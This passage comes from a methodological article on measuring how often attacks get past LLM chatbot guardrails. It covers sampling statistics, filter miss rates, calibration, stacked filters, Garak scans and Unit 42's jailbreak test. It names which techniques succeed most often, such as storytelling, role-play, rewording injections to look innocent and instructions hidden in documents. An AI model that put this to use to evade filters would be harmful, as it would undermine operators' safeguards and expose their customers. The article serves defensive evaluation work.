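For the retailer, 50 failed attempts to make the chatbot swear are compatible with a success rate as high as one in 17, which might be tolerable. In the customer data row, 200 failed role-play attempts are compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. If 1,000 people a year tried a similar approach, that rate would mean 15 leaks. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, which would take 50 hours for a person who judges one reply a minute.

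The retailer could also combine the four cells of the customer data row. If all 800 attempts failed, the bound would be about 0.4%. But this bound applies only to an even mix of the four techniques, and real attackers may strongly prefer one of them.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the retailer got it by fixing the attacks that worked. Suppose 5 of 200 prompts succeed, and the retailer adjusts a filter until those five fail, then reruns the same 200. The new count of zero shows that the repairs worked, but the formula doesn't apply because the retailer adjusted the filter to block those prompts. The retailer needs new prompts to find out whether similar attacks still get through.

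### Prompts that resemble one another

Everything so far assumes that the attempts are independent, and test prompts rarely are. Testers often write an attack template and insert different requests into it. If the story about working in the warehouse gets the attacker an address, it will probably also get them a phone number, so the second result adds little to the first.

Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household. The standard measure of the cost is the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling:

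design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts from each template and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template. When *ρ* is 0, results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and when *ρ* is 1, a template's prompts either all succeed or all fail. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would provide the same information.

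With 100 prompts from 10 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is about 18. Adding more prompts from the same templates barely helps:

| Prompts | Templates | Design effect (*ρ* = 0.5) | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.5 | 67 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50.5 | 20 |

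If 6 of the 100 prompts succeed, the Wilson interval for independent prompts is 2.8% to 12.5%. Using a sample size of 18 instead of 100 widens it to about 1% to 26%. This is an approximation, but it gives a fair idea of how much precision is lost.

Qiu shows the effect of ignoring this problem with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths questions that contains many variants of each template. When a small maths model answered 100 questions from 100 templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When the 100 questions came from only 10 templates, it typically varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were no wider in the second case, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

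In that experiment, the correlation within a maths template was about 0.74. In a set of programming tasks, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04, so concentrating the test on a few projects hurt the estimate much less. Qiu didn't study attacks, and the two figures are too far apart to suggest a value for attacks. The correlation within an attack template seems more likely to be high, as it was for the maths templates, because the wording of the story is usually what fools the model, but a tester should measure it.

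The tester has to log which template each prompt came from so that Miller's formula can estimate a corrected standard error from the results. On one reading comprehension test, the corrected figure was three times the naive one. On a maths test that posed the same questions in several languages, it was almost twice as large. A retailer that translates its prompts into a second language should therefore expect to gain less than twice the information.

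The correction is least reliable when there are only a few templates. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it were still too narrow in small samples. Qiu's remedy is to estimate *ρ* from an earlier test, preferably one with at least 15 different sources, and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage for single attempts to between 93% and 98%, but it failed for any-of-16 rates, where coverage was as low as 76%.

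When no attack succeeds, the estimate of the correlation has to come from an earlier test, because identical results contain no information about it. If all 100 prompts from the 10 templates fail and the true correlation is 0.5, the upper bound on the bypass rate is roughly 10% to 15%, depending on the exact model, whereas the formula for independent prompts gives 3%.

The Singapore agency's 33,600 templated prompts consist of 21 versions of each basic prompt. If the results for those versions had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would provide as much information as about 3,050 independent prompts. The true figure could be even lower, because prompts that share an attack template are related too.

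#### Sending the same prompt again

Repeated attempts with one prompt are also related. The chatbot's replies vary, so sending a prompt five times gives a better estimate of how often that prompt works, but no information about other prompts. Miller separates the variation due to the choice of prompts from the variation due to randomness in the replies, and repetition reduces only the second.

If the success rates of individual prompts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, sending each prompt twice cuts the variance of the estimated average rate by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. Sending 40 prompts five times each then gives about as much precision as 86 independent attempts. A tester who entered 200 as the sample size in the Wilson formula would get an interval that was much too narrow.

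A 5% bypass rate could mean that every prompt works one time in 20, or that one prompt in 20 works every time. The difference matters to a company because, in the second case, an attacker who finds the right wording can use it at will, though the company also has a specific weakness to repair. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) describes how to tell these cases apart using mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each LLM. A group of LLMs averaged about 83% on both of two sets of reasoning tasks, but in one set the answers to individual questions were more consistent and success varied more from question to question.

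Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls it, because this can change the rate as well as the noise. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature moves the expected score from 67% to 75%. The retailer's customers will use the chatbot at its normal setting, so that is the one to test.

### Borrowing information from other categories

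A company with many categories may have only 20 attempts in some of them. One category might have 4 successful attacks and another none, and the intervals around both rates would be very wide. Partial pooling improves these estimates by using results from the other categories. It moves each category's estimated rate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest for categories with the least data.

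The calculation starts with a prior, which expresses what the company would expect of a category before testing it. For rates, the most convenient form is a beta distribution, because it works like a set of imaginary earlier tests. If similar categories have averaged 5%, and the company wants this to count for as much as 40 tests, it starts with 2 imaginary successes and 38 imaginary failures. Then it adds the real results:

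pooled estimate = (2 + successes) / (40 + attempts)

For a category with 4 successes in 20, the estimate is 6/60, or 10%. For a category with none in 20, it is 2/60, or 3.3%. With more real data, the prior matters less:

| Result | ASR | Pooled estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 17.5% |

The pooled intervals are also narrower. For 4 successes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 8% to 42%, while the pooled Bayesian interval runs from about 4% to 19%. The narrowing comes entirely from the assumption that the bypass rates in other categories are a good guide to the rate in this one.

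Rather than guess the weight of 40, a company should estimate it from how much the categories' ASRs differ. The prior should get a large weight if the ASRs vary no more than chance would explain, since the categories are then probably alike, and a small weight if they vary a great deal. Bowyer and colleagues use this beta-binomial model for groups of related questions and estimate the average rate and the weight together. In their simulations of such groups, it was the only method whose intervals were accurate at every sample size.

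However, they were estimating the overall rate, and they simulated their data from the same model they used for the analysis. A retailer with four categories has little data on how much categories differ, so the prior's weight will be uncertain. The retailer can at least try several weights. The category with 4 successes in 20 tests has an estimate of 15% if the prior is worth 10 tests and 7.5% if it is worth 100. If the company would make a different decision at 15% than at 7.5%, it should run more tests of that category.

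Pooling is misleading when a category really is different. Suppose the retailer has just connected the chatbot to its refund system, and the 4 successes in 20 were all unauthorised refunds. The new connection was a good reason to expect a higher bypass rate in that category than in the others. Pooling cuts the estimate from 20% to 10%, and so halves the expected number of fraudulent refunds, because of results from tests unrelated to refunds. Partial pooling reduces the average error across categories, but a company testing its guardrails is usually looking for the category that differs from the rest.

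Uneven prompt difficulty makes categories hard to compare, and it also makes their average a poor guide for adjusting each category's estimate. If one category's test is easy and another's is hard, the average reflects the test writers' choices, so pulling the two estimates towards it improves neither.

Pooling is safer for categories that depend on the same guardrail, such as leaks of addresses and leaks of purchase histories when the same search limits protect both. Bowyer and colleagues mostly avoid informative priors, because the right one is rarely known and a badly chosen one introduces bias. A retailer that does pool should keep the raw counts next to the pooled estimates in its risk profile, so readers can see how much pooling changed each estimate.

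### What an interval leaves out

All of these intervals describe sampling error, the variation that comes from testing some attacks and not others. They don't account for the possibility that the tester sampled the wrong attacks.

Miller's formulas assume that the test questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that the two need different intervals. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they account for the choice of questions. The difference between two LLMs can therefore be statistically significant on a benchmark but not on the wider population.

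The retailer needs the second kind of figure, but even this covers only questions *similar to* those in the test. Nobody has a list of future attacks to draw from, so testers use prompts they wrote themselves or found in public collections, and the measured bypass rate could be too low or too high as a result. Vendors may have trained their filters on the public prompts, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Unit 42's prompts, on the other hand, had already worked elsewhere and were presumably more dangerous than what an ordinary user would try.

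More testing doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example, the retailer's true bypass rate was 3% because most attackers wanted a single address, but a test with equal numbers of prompts for the two goals gave 6%. With 10,000 attempts, the 95% interval would run from about 5.6% to 6.5%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. More testing doesn't remove the judge's errors either, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors tend to inflate rates that are truly low.

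The binomial model treats each attempt as independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it and may post it online. Suppose one wording in 500 gets past the retailer's guardrails every time. A test of 200 random wordings would probably miss it, and the upper bound of 1.5% would be correct for randomly chosen wordings. Once that wording is public, most attacks might use it, and the bypass rate could approach 100% without any change to the chatbot.

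The chatbot also changes, so an interval from March applies only to the March configuration. No formula can widen the interval by the right amount to account for later changes, so deciding whether it still holds in June takes judgement or another test.

Official guidance is still thin on these points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends varied test items and conditions close to real use. The network, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, wrote it mainly for tests of what models can do and explicitly left out adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. NIST's advice to state the assumptions behind each figure still applies to attacks. For a bypass rate, that means recording the date and configuration, where the prompts came from, how many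 templates they used, how many attempts were allowed per goal and who judged the replies.

The retailer can also work out how much its assumptions matter. If single addresses leak in 1% of attacks and customer lists in 11%, the bypass rate must lie between 1% and 11%, whatever the mix of those two goals. If at least half of the attackers in its logs ask for single addresses, the top of the range falls to 6%. This range has no confidence level, and uncertainty in the two measured rates would widen it.

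## Controlled tests of filters on their own

Testing a filter takes the fewest resources when the chatbot is left out. The tester collects attacks and legitimate messages, labels each one, and sends them straight to the filter, which scores them. One run gives the miss rate and the false-block rate at every threshold, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores.

The retailer's input filter might produce these results:

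| Threshold | Customer data attacks missed (of 200) | Refund attacks missed (of 100) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 1,000) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 8 (4%) | 25 (25%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| 0.5 | 20 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| 0.8 | 46 (23%) | 65 (65%) | 0 (0%) |

At every threshold, the filter is far worse at spotting refund attacks than attacks of the other kind. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches more of both but blocks ten times as many customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a blocked customer.

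Testing a filter on its own keeps the model, the system prompt and the retrieved documents from affecting the result, so if the miss rate on the same messages changes after an update, the change came from the filter. The test also doesn't require anyone to judge replies. But it leaves out the model and any later filters, so it can't measure the bypass rate.

### Three filters and four kinds of attack

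*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three freely available prompt-injection filters: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each filter's threshold to block 1% of 399 ordinary harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the attacks. A company does much the same when it tunes a filter before launch and then leaves it unchanged.

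The attacks included injections typed directly by a user, and jailbreaks, which are prompts (often role-play) meant to get around a model's refusals. The rest were instructions hidden in emails and tables. Some of these told the model to add scams or misinformation to its answer. Others only changed how it answered, for example by making it switch language. The miss rates, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

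| Attacks | Number | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% (10.4–16.9) | 1.0% (0.3–2.0) | 8.3% (5.8–11.4) |
| Direct injections | 263 | 54.8% (48.3–60.5) | 53.2% (46.8–59.3) | 83.7% (79.1–87.8) |
| Hidden, harmful content | 60 | 65.0% (53.3–76.7) | 21.7% (11.7–33.3) | 90.0% (81.7–96.7) |
| Hidden, changed behaviour | 150 | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 96.7% (93.3–99.3) |

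The larger Prompt Guard missed 1% of one kind of attack and 69% of another at the same threshold, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

The intervals come from the bootstrap, an alternative to formulas such as Wilson's. Biswas drew 1,000 new samples from the attacks with replacement, recalculated the miss rate for each, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This treats the attacks as independent, but the 210 hidden instructions belong to only seven types, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

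Labeling test prompts correctly matters as much as sample size. Biswas at first counted every hidden instruction in a public collection as an attack, including harmless ones such as a request to recommend a book. A filter is arguably right to pass those, so Biswas removed them and recalculated the miss rates.

#### Whether a different threshold would help

At the thresholds that blocked 1% of ordinary prompts, ProtectAI-v2 blocked 39.7% of the harmless emails and tables, the larger Prompt Guard blocked 14.5% and the smaller one blocked 2.7%. When Biswas reset ProtectAI-v2 to block only 1% of these documents, it missed more than 98% of the hidden instructions. No threshold can fix this, because harmless documents often score as high as attacks.

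Biswas also told an ordinary LLM to act as a filter. It missed 80.5% of the instructions that changed the model's behaviour, a rate similar to the previous filter's. However, it blocked only 0.1% of the harmless documents, and about 91% of the time it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless document. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more attacks while blocking few additional harmless documents, so this filter needs a new setting rather than the replacement that the previous one needs.

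#### How confident the misses were

Biswas also measured severity, which is the average of one minus the score across the missed attacks. It was at least 0.99 for every filter and kind of attack, which suggests that the filters rated these attacks as almost certainly harmless. Severity was high partly because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that got through had a severity of at least 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that missed attacks typically scored well below the threshold. A company that sent only borderline messages to a human reviewer would therefore probably still miss most of these attacks.

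Biswas gives no severity figure when a filter missed fewer than ten attacks. This excludes one figure, the larger Prompt Guard's severity on jailbreaks, because it missed only four. Its miss rate can still be reported because it is based on all 396 jailbreaks, while the severity would be an average of four scores. A company could sensibly require the same minimum of ten misses before drawing conclusions about what its missed attacks have in common.

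#### Whether the missed attacks worked

To find out whether the misses mattered, Biswas gave the documents with hidden instructions to two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and asked for summaries. The models had no other defence. The instructions worked 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one.

The larger Prompt Guard missed 117 of the 210 hidden instructions, or 56%. Only 25% of the 210 both got past it and worked on the larger model, less than half the miss rate. But the filter wasn't selectively stopping the attacks that would have worked. Those it missed worked 44% of the time and those it caught would have worked 37% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Of all the attacks that worked on the larger model, caught or not, the larger Prompt Guard missed 60%, ProtectAI-v2 missed 64%, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%.

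These rates don't transfer to a company's chatbot. The most reliable attack worked every time, but it made the model write with emoji, which the retailer may not prohibit.

A filter's miss rate can also rise while the attacks become less likely to work, and a test of the filter alone would show only the first change. When Biswas had another model reword 91 attacks to look innocent, the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. But the reworded attacks worked on the smaller Qwen model only 15% of the time, down from 39%.

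### Comparing filters across subjects and languages

Unit 42, a security vendor, compared three cloud platforms and sorted their input filters' misses by technique. Role-play accounted for most of the misses on each platform (42 on the first, 10 on the second and 7 on the third). But Unit 42 doesn't say how many of its 123 attack prompts used role-play, so readers can't calculate a miss rate for that technique. It doesn't give miss rates by category of harm either. Its totals also conflict, with 58 misses for the first platform in one table and 51 in another.

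Requests to review harmless code caused the first platform's only false block, all six of the second's and 25 of the third's. Any of these filters might therefore annoy users of a programming assistant, even though two of them blocked less than 1% of harmless prompts overall.

#### Business fields

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters across eight fields, including law, finance and education. Some of the team work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. They collected more than 150 real policies, had language models write messages that broke the rules, and then made a harmless counterpart of each message on the same subject, producing over 100,000 examples. A filter can't do well on this set by reacting to sensitive words, because the harmless messages contain them too.

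The study reports recall, the share of violations a filter catches, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the filter's blocks that are correct. Because about half the examples are harmless, these two figures imply an approximate false-block rate:

false-block rate ≈ 2 × recall / F1 − recall − 1

The table gives the miss rate followed by this implied false-block rate for four of the filters:

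| Filter | Messaging | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 15% / 39% | 36% / 3% | 35% / 23% | 14% / 29% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 64% / 10% | 13% / 92% | 69% / 9% | 14% / 10% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 18% / 48% | 26% / 11% | 16% / 27% | 10% / 22% |
| LLM Guard | 22% / 25% | 44% / 1% | 48% / 13% | 10% / 25% |

A different filter has the lowest miss rate in each field, although the top two in cybersecurity are practically tied. LlamaGuard 2 comes first in law only because it blocks almost everything, including about nine in ten harmless messages. A law firm would do better with Granite Guardian, which misses twice as many violations but blocks only about one harmless message in nine. Several of these filters date from 2024 or earlier, so the fact that the ranking changes between fields matters more than which filter comes first.

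The comparison is fair only within a column, where every filter saw the same examples.

Updating a filter can also make it worse at detecting some categories. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 score across categories rose from 0.29 for the first LlamaGuard to 0.61 for the fourth. The score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third version and the fourth.

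The ranking changed again when Kang and colleagues added text designed to fool the filters. In human resources, the larger Granite Guardian had caught more of the plain violations than WildGuard. The team then tested both filters on disguised versions of violations the filters had caught. Granite Guardian missed 99% of these and WildGuard missed 35%.

#### A test in Dutch

Most public tests use English. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), a post from the AI consultancy ML6, describes a test of four commercial products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. Most of the harmful prompts were prompt injections or other attempts to get around a policy. The products ran at or near their default settings.

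| Product | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 36.2% | 10.9% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 15.4% | 15.5% |

ML6 ranks Cisco first for its balance of the two errors. Sendín's biography on the same page mentions earlier collaborations with Cisco, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't invalidate the result. The test also used default settings, which complicates the comparison because AWS might have caught many more attacks at a stricter setting. ML6 doesn't report results by category.

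On the English examples in GuardSet-X, Amazon's filter caught more violations than Azure Content Safety in all eight fields, but in ML6's Dutch test, Azure caught nearly twice as many as Amazon's. We can't tell how much the language mattered, because ML6 didn't run an English version. It also added Prompt Shield, Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, and tested different attacks a year later. A retailer with Dutch customers could measure the effect of language by translating the same messages and running both versions at the same threshold.

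### Whether a score is a probability

A filter score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the message is an attack only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are attacks. To measure calibration, a tester groups messages by score, finds the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the calibration error.

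*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which proposes a new filter, reports this error for ten existing ones. The filters' averages over seven public test sets ranged from about 9.5 to 26 percentage points. Some commercial filters provide no score. Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that scores from LLM-based filters can be read as calibrated probabilities.

A filter that is calibrated on a test set can become miscalibrated when attacks are rarer. Suppose half the messages in the test set are attacks, and the filter's scores are accurate there. Among messages that score 0.8, there are four attacks for every harmless message. If only one real message in 100 is an attack, there are 99 harmless messages for every attack overall, so the ratio at that score becomes 4 to 99, and a score of 0.8 means roughly a 4% chance of an attack.

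New attacks cause a different problem, because the filter learned its scoring from older attacks. In the Biswas study, ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded injections an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone, but 0.07 when the same injections were inside an ordinary document, because the surrounding text made them look safe.

A low calibration error doesn't rule this out. On hidden instructions with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of only 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up about 7% of that test set, so a useless filter that scored every message 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. Biswas therefore goes too far in taking the 0.91 as evidence of severe miscalibration. But the result does show that a company can't infer a miss rate from a calibration error.

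#### Predicting how a reply will end

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make the score a real probability by changing what it predicts. Their filter processes the start of a reply and estimates the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe.

ProbGuard was trained to predict how likely a partly written reply is to end up unsafe. For each training example, a model was stopped after its first few tokens (words or parts of words), then finished the reply 16 times, with some randomness. A second model judged each version. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 25%. ProbGuard learned to predict this figure from the user's prompt and the 50 most likely choices for each token so far. Those choices contain information that the written words don't, such as whether the model nearly refused.

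When ProbGuard was protecting Qwen3-8B, its calibration error on one test set was 2.5 percentage points after ten tokens, compared with 9.8 for the best of 13 alternatives. Across three models and three test sets, its average error was 72% lower than that of the best alternative. The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the alternatives were designed to classify text rather than predict how a reply would end.

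The team also tried six attack techniques on two sets of 100 harmful requests. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on one set and 38% on the other. With ProbGuard, no technique succeeded more than once in 100 attempts. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 5%. Huang and colleagues don't report attacks tuned to evade ProbGuard, or a false-block rate for these tests.

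The probabilities are also limited by the accuracy of the model that judged the training replies, which agreed with a public dataset's labels about 94% of the time. A company that rents its model may be unable to use ProbGuard at all, because ProbGuard needs the likely choices for each token and the supplier may not provide them.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Suppose the retailer has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so 1% of all attacks get past both. If both filters miss the same attacks, the second one adds nothing and 10% get through.

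Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the filters' misses. When both miss rates are 10%, this simplifies to 1% + *ρ* × 9%:

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both |
|---:|---:|
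| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this dependence for filters that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two LLM filters each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both filters, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the LLM filters, almost exactly what independence predicts.

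This suggests combining filters that work in different ways, but Yang's evidence has limits. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the LLM filter, too few to establish that the two fail independently. Nobody was trying to evade the filters, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and other subjects they weren't written for.

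Yang also found that improving one filter may not improve the combination. Adding rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three LLM filters had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but caught two or three that each group had missed.

Unit 42's results leave the same question open for a real product. The underlying model refused 109 of the 123 attacks, leaving 14. On the first platform, five attacks produced harmful replies with only the input filter on, and five with only the output filter on. If the model behaved the same way in both runs, using both filters could have left anywhere from none to five. Unit 42 didn't run them together. (It also gives conflicting counts of what the output filters blocked, so even the two fives are uncertain.)

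Combining filters also increases false blocks. Two filters that each block 5% of legitimate messages will together block between 5% and 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an open model from 2023. They tested each safeguard alone and predicted from the results that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The prediction also understated how often attacks succeeded wherever the test was precise enough to tell. Such predictions fail partly because some safeguards alter the prompt, so later ones receive different text than they did when tested alone.

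The retailer therefore has to test its layers together, which it can do by sending every attack to both filters and recording both results, even when the first filter would have blocked the message. With 200 attacks in a category and a miss rate of 10% for each filter, independent filters would both miss about two attacks, while filters as closely related as Yang's LLM pair would both miss about ten. The retailer should repeat this for each attack technique, because one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocked every prompt made with one technique and none made with another. If either filter rewrites messages, or if the model's refusals matter, only a test of the whole chatbot will give the combined rate.

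## Scans of whole chatbots

A company can test its model and filters together by scanning the finished chatbot. A scanner is a program that sends a chatbot a large set of attacks, records the replies and counts the successes. The result is an ASR for the whole system, not the miss rate of one filter.

### How Garak works

Garak is a free, open-source scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, most of them at the chip maker Nvidia, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the computers on a network by sending out messages and analysing the responses. A scan has four steps:

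1. A generator connects Garak to the target. It delivers a prompt and returns the reply, whether the target is a bare model or a company's whole chatbot.
2. A probe sends the attacks. Each probe looks for one kind of failure, such as toxic language or leaked training data, and may send thousands of prompts. Garak collects several replies to each prompt because the replies vary.
3. A detector scores each reply, either by searching for telltale words or by using a classifier.
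4. An evaluator turns the scores into a count. According to Garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit by default.

Garak's *Reading the results* shows a small scan of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with a probe for profanity. One detector searched the 20 replies for insults that refer to animals and found none. Another searched the same replies for insults about mental disability and found them in three, a failure rate of 15%. The failure rate therefore depends on the detector as well as the probe.

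Most of Garak's detectors apply fixed rules, and Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found that their labels are often unreliable.

Garak saves every prompt, reply and score in a log, so a company can count the results again by its own rules. Its summary groups the probes by the categories in a published list, such as OWASP's. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a different list gives different top-level results, and advise choosing one that suits the target.

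### Scanning an application

To make a whole chatbot scannable, Goh and colleagues recommend that developers provide a single API, a connection through which the scanner can send a message and receive the chatbot's final reply. The test then covers everything in between, including the filters, the system prompt and the search. The scan doesn't show which guardrail stopped an attack, so the retailer would have to match the scan log against its filters' logs to find out.

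The parts of an application can affect each other in ways that a test of the bare model would miss. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes an application whose developers added defensive instructions to its prompt. With OpenAI's GPT-oss as the model, one attack worked in five of ten trials before the change and in none afterwards. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the same attack went from six successes to ten. Ten trials are too few to be sure that the instructions made Llama more vulnerable, but the instructions clearly didn't protect it.

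In the same experiments, one model's refusals grew shorter and firmer as the testers repeated a prompt within a single conversation. A scanner should therefore start a new conversation for each attempt, unless the threat model is an attacker who keeps trying in the same one.

What counts as a failure also depends on the application. A general-purpose detector can recognise a slur, but it can't determine whether an address belongs to one of the retailer's customers. The retailer would need to write its own probe, with prompts for its test goals, and its own detector, which compares each reply with the fictional customer records in the test database.

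Reading the reply may not be enough to detect a successful attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that harmless text can accompany a serious failure, such as a silently changed database query. If the retailer's chatbot can issue refunds, the detector has to check the account as well as the reply. The retailer should also run the scan on a copy of the system, since a successful attack on the live one would pay out real money.

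Garak's developers are adapting it to test applications. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour the attack tries to produce, and reports the results in a grid of techniques and intents. The retailer's grid of categories and techniques has the same form. Garak also tests how the chatbot responds to plain requests, because an attack technique makes no difference if the chatbot would have complied without it. As of July 2026, the developers called CAS experimental and incomplete.

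### A pilot on two government chatbots

Goh and colleagues scanned two chatbots that Singapore's government technology agency was about to open to the public. They wanted to estimate roughly how well each would withstand simple or common attacks from an average or fairly knowledgeable user, rather than an expert.

The team used the 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 templated ones described earlier. An LLM judge decided whether the chatbot had refused, and the safety score is the share of replies that the judge counted as safe. The team kept the two levels of prompts separate to see how much the attack templates lowered that score.

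Treating only refusals as safe is cautious, and it suits an agency that wants its chatbots to stay out of certain subjects. But it also counts harmless answers as successful attacks, so the ASR will generally be higher than if only harmful replies counted.

The two chatbots responded quite differently, which Goh and colleagues attribute to the chatbots' different configurations and contexts. The scan found problems early enough for the developers to fix them before launch, and it made the managers more confident. The team published no overall or per-category scores and no results for the underlying models. The pilot shows that an organisation can use the same prompts and judge on two applications, but it doesn't estimate how much the guardrails reduced the ASR.

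A company could make that comparison by sending the same prompts to the bare model. Suppose the retailer makes 150 attempts to get abusive language, and 30 (20%) work on the bare model and 6 (4%) on the full chatbot. If four of those six also worked on the bare model, the application stopped 26 successful attacks and let through two new ones. Those two are worth checking, because they may be chance, since replies vary, or something in the system prompt or the retrieved documents may have made the model more likely to comply.

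The comparison is impossible for some categories. A bare model can't leak the retailer's customer addresses because it has no access to them, so connecting the chatbot to the database creates the whole risk.

### Seventeen public products in 2024

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, published in early 2025, reports a test of 17 consumer products with results as of 10 November 2024. The products have changed since then, so the rates are out of date, but the test shows how much the rates depend on the way a tester adds up the results. The article also recommends the kind of filters that security vendors such as Unit 42's parent company offer.

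The team chose the products from a list of the 50 most popular generative AI websites and didn't name them in the results. The products' web pages made automation difficult, so people sent the prompts and judged the replies by hand. The tests covered eight goals and eight techniques, six that needed one message and two that needed a conversation. For each technique, the team wrote five prompts and sent each one five times, for 25 attempts per product and goal.

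| Goal | One-message techniques (2,550 attempts) | Conversations (850 attempts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious software | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Advice on crime | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| Revealing the system prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Revealing training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Revealing personal data | 0% | 0% |

The rates for the other three goals (self-harm, hateful content and weapons) fell between those in the first two rows.

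Unit 42 concludes that conversations work better than single messages for producing harmful content. It acknowledges that it picked the two most effective conversation techniques while testing a wider range of single messages, which biases the comparison. The single-message figures average six techniques with very different success rates. Hiding a request in a story worked in 52% to 74% of attempts, depending on the goal, and role-play worked in 49% to 70%. A once-famous technique that gives the model an unrestricted persona worked in less than 10%, and repeating a word thousands of times never produced harmful content. For malicious software, the storytelling technique worked more often than either conversation technique.

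The averages are low, but some individual rates are much higher. All the one-message successes in revealing a system prompt came from a single technique, which worked 9.9% of the time. An attacker who knew which technique to use would have had about six times the average 1.6% chance of success.

The result for training data is even more uneven across products. The 0.4% is 10 successes in 2,550 attempts, and all 10 used the repeated word. Unit 42 found only one product still vulnerable to this, so the successes presumably came from the 25 repeated-word attempts on that product, a rate of 40%. That is a serious problem for its operator, but the test found no such weakness in the other 16 products.

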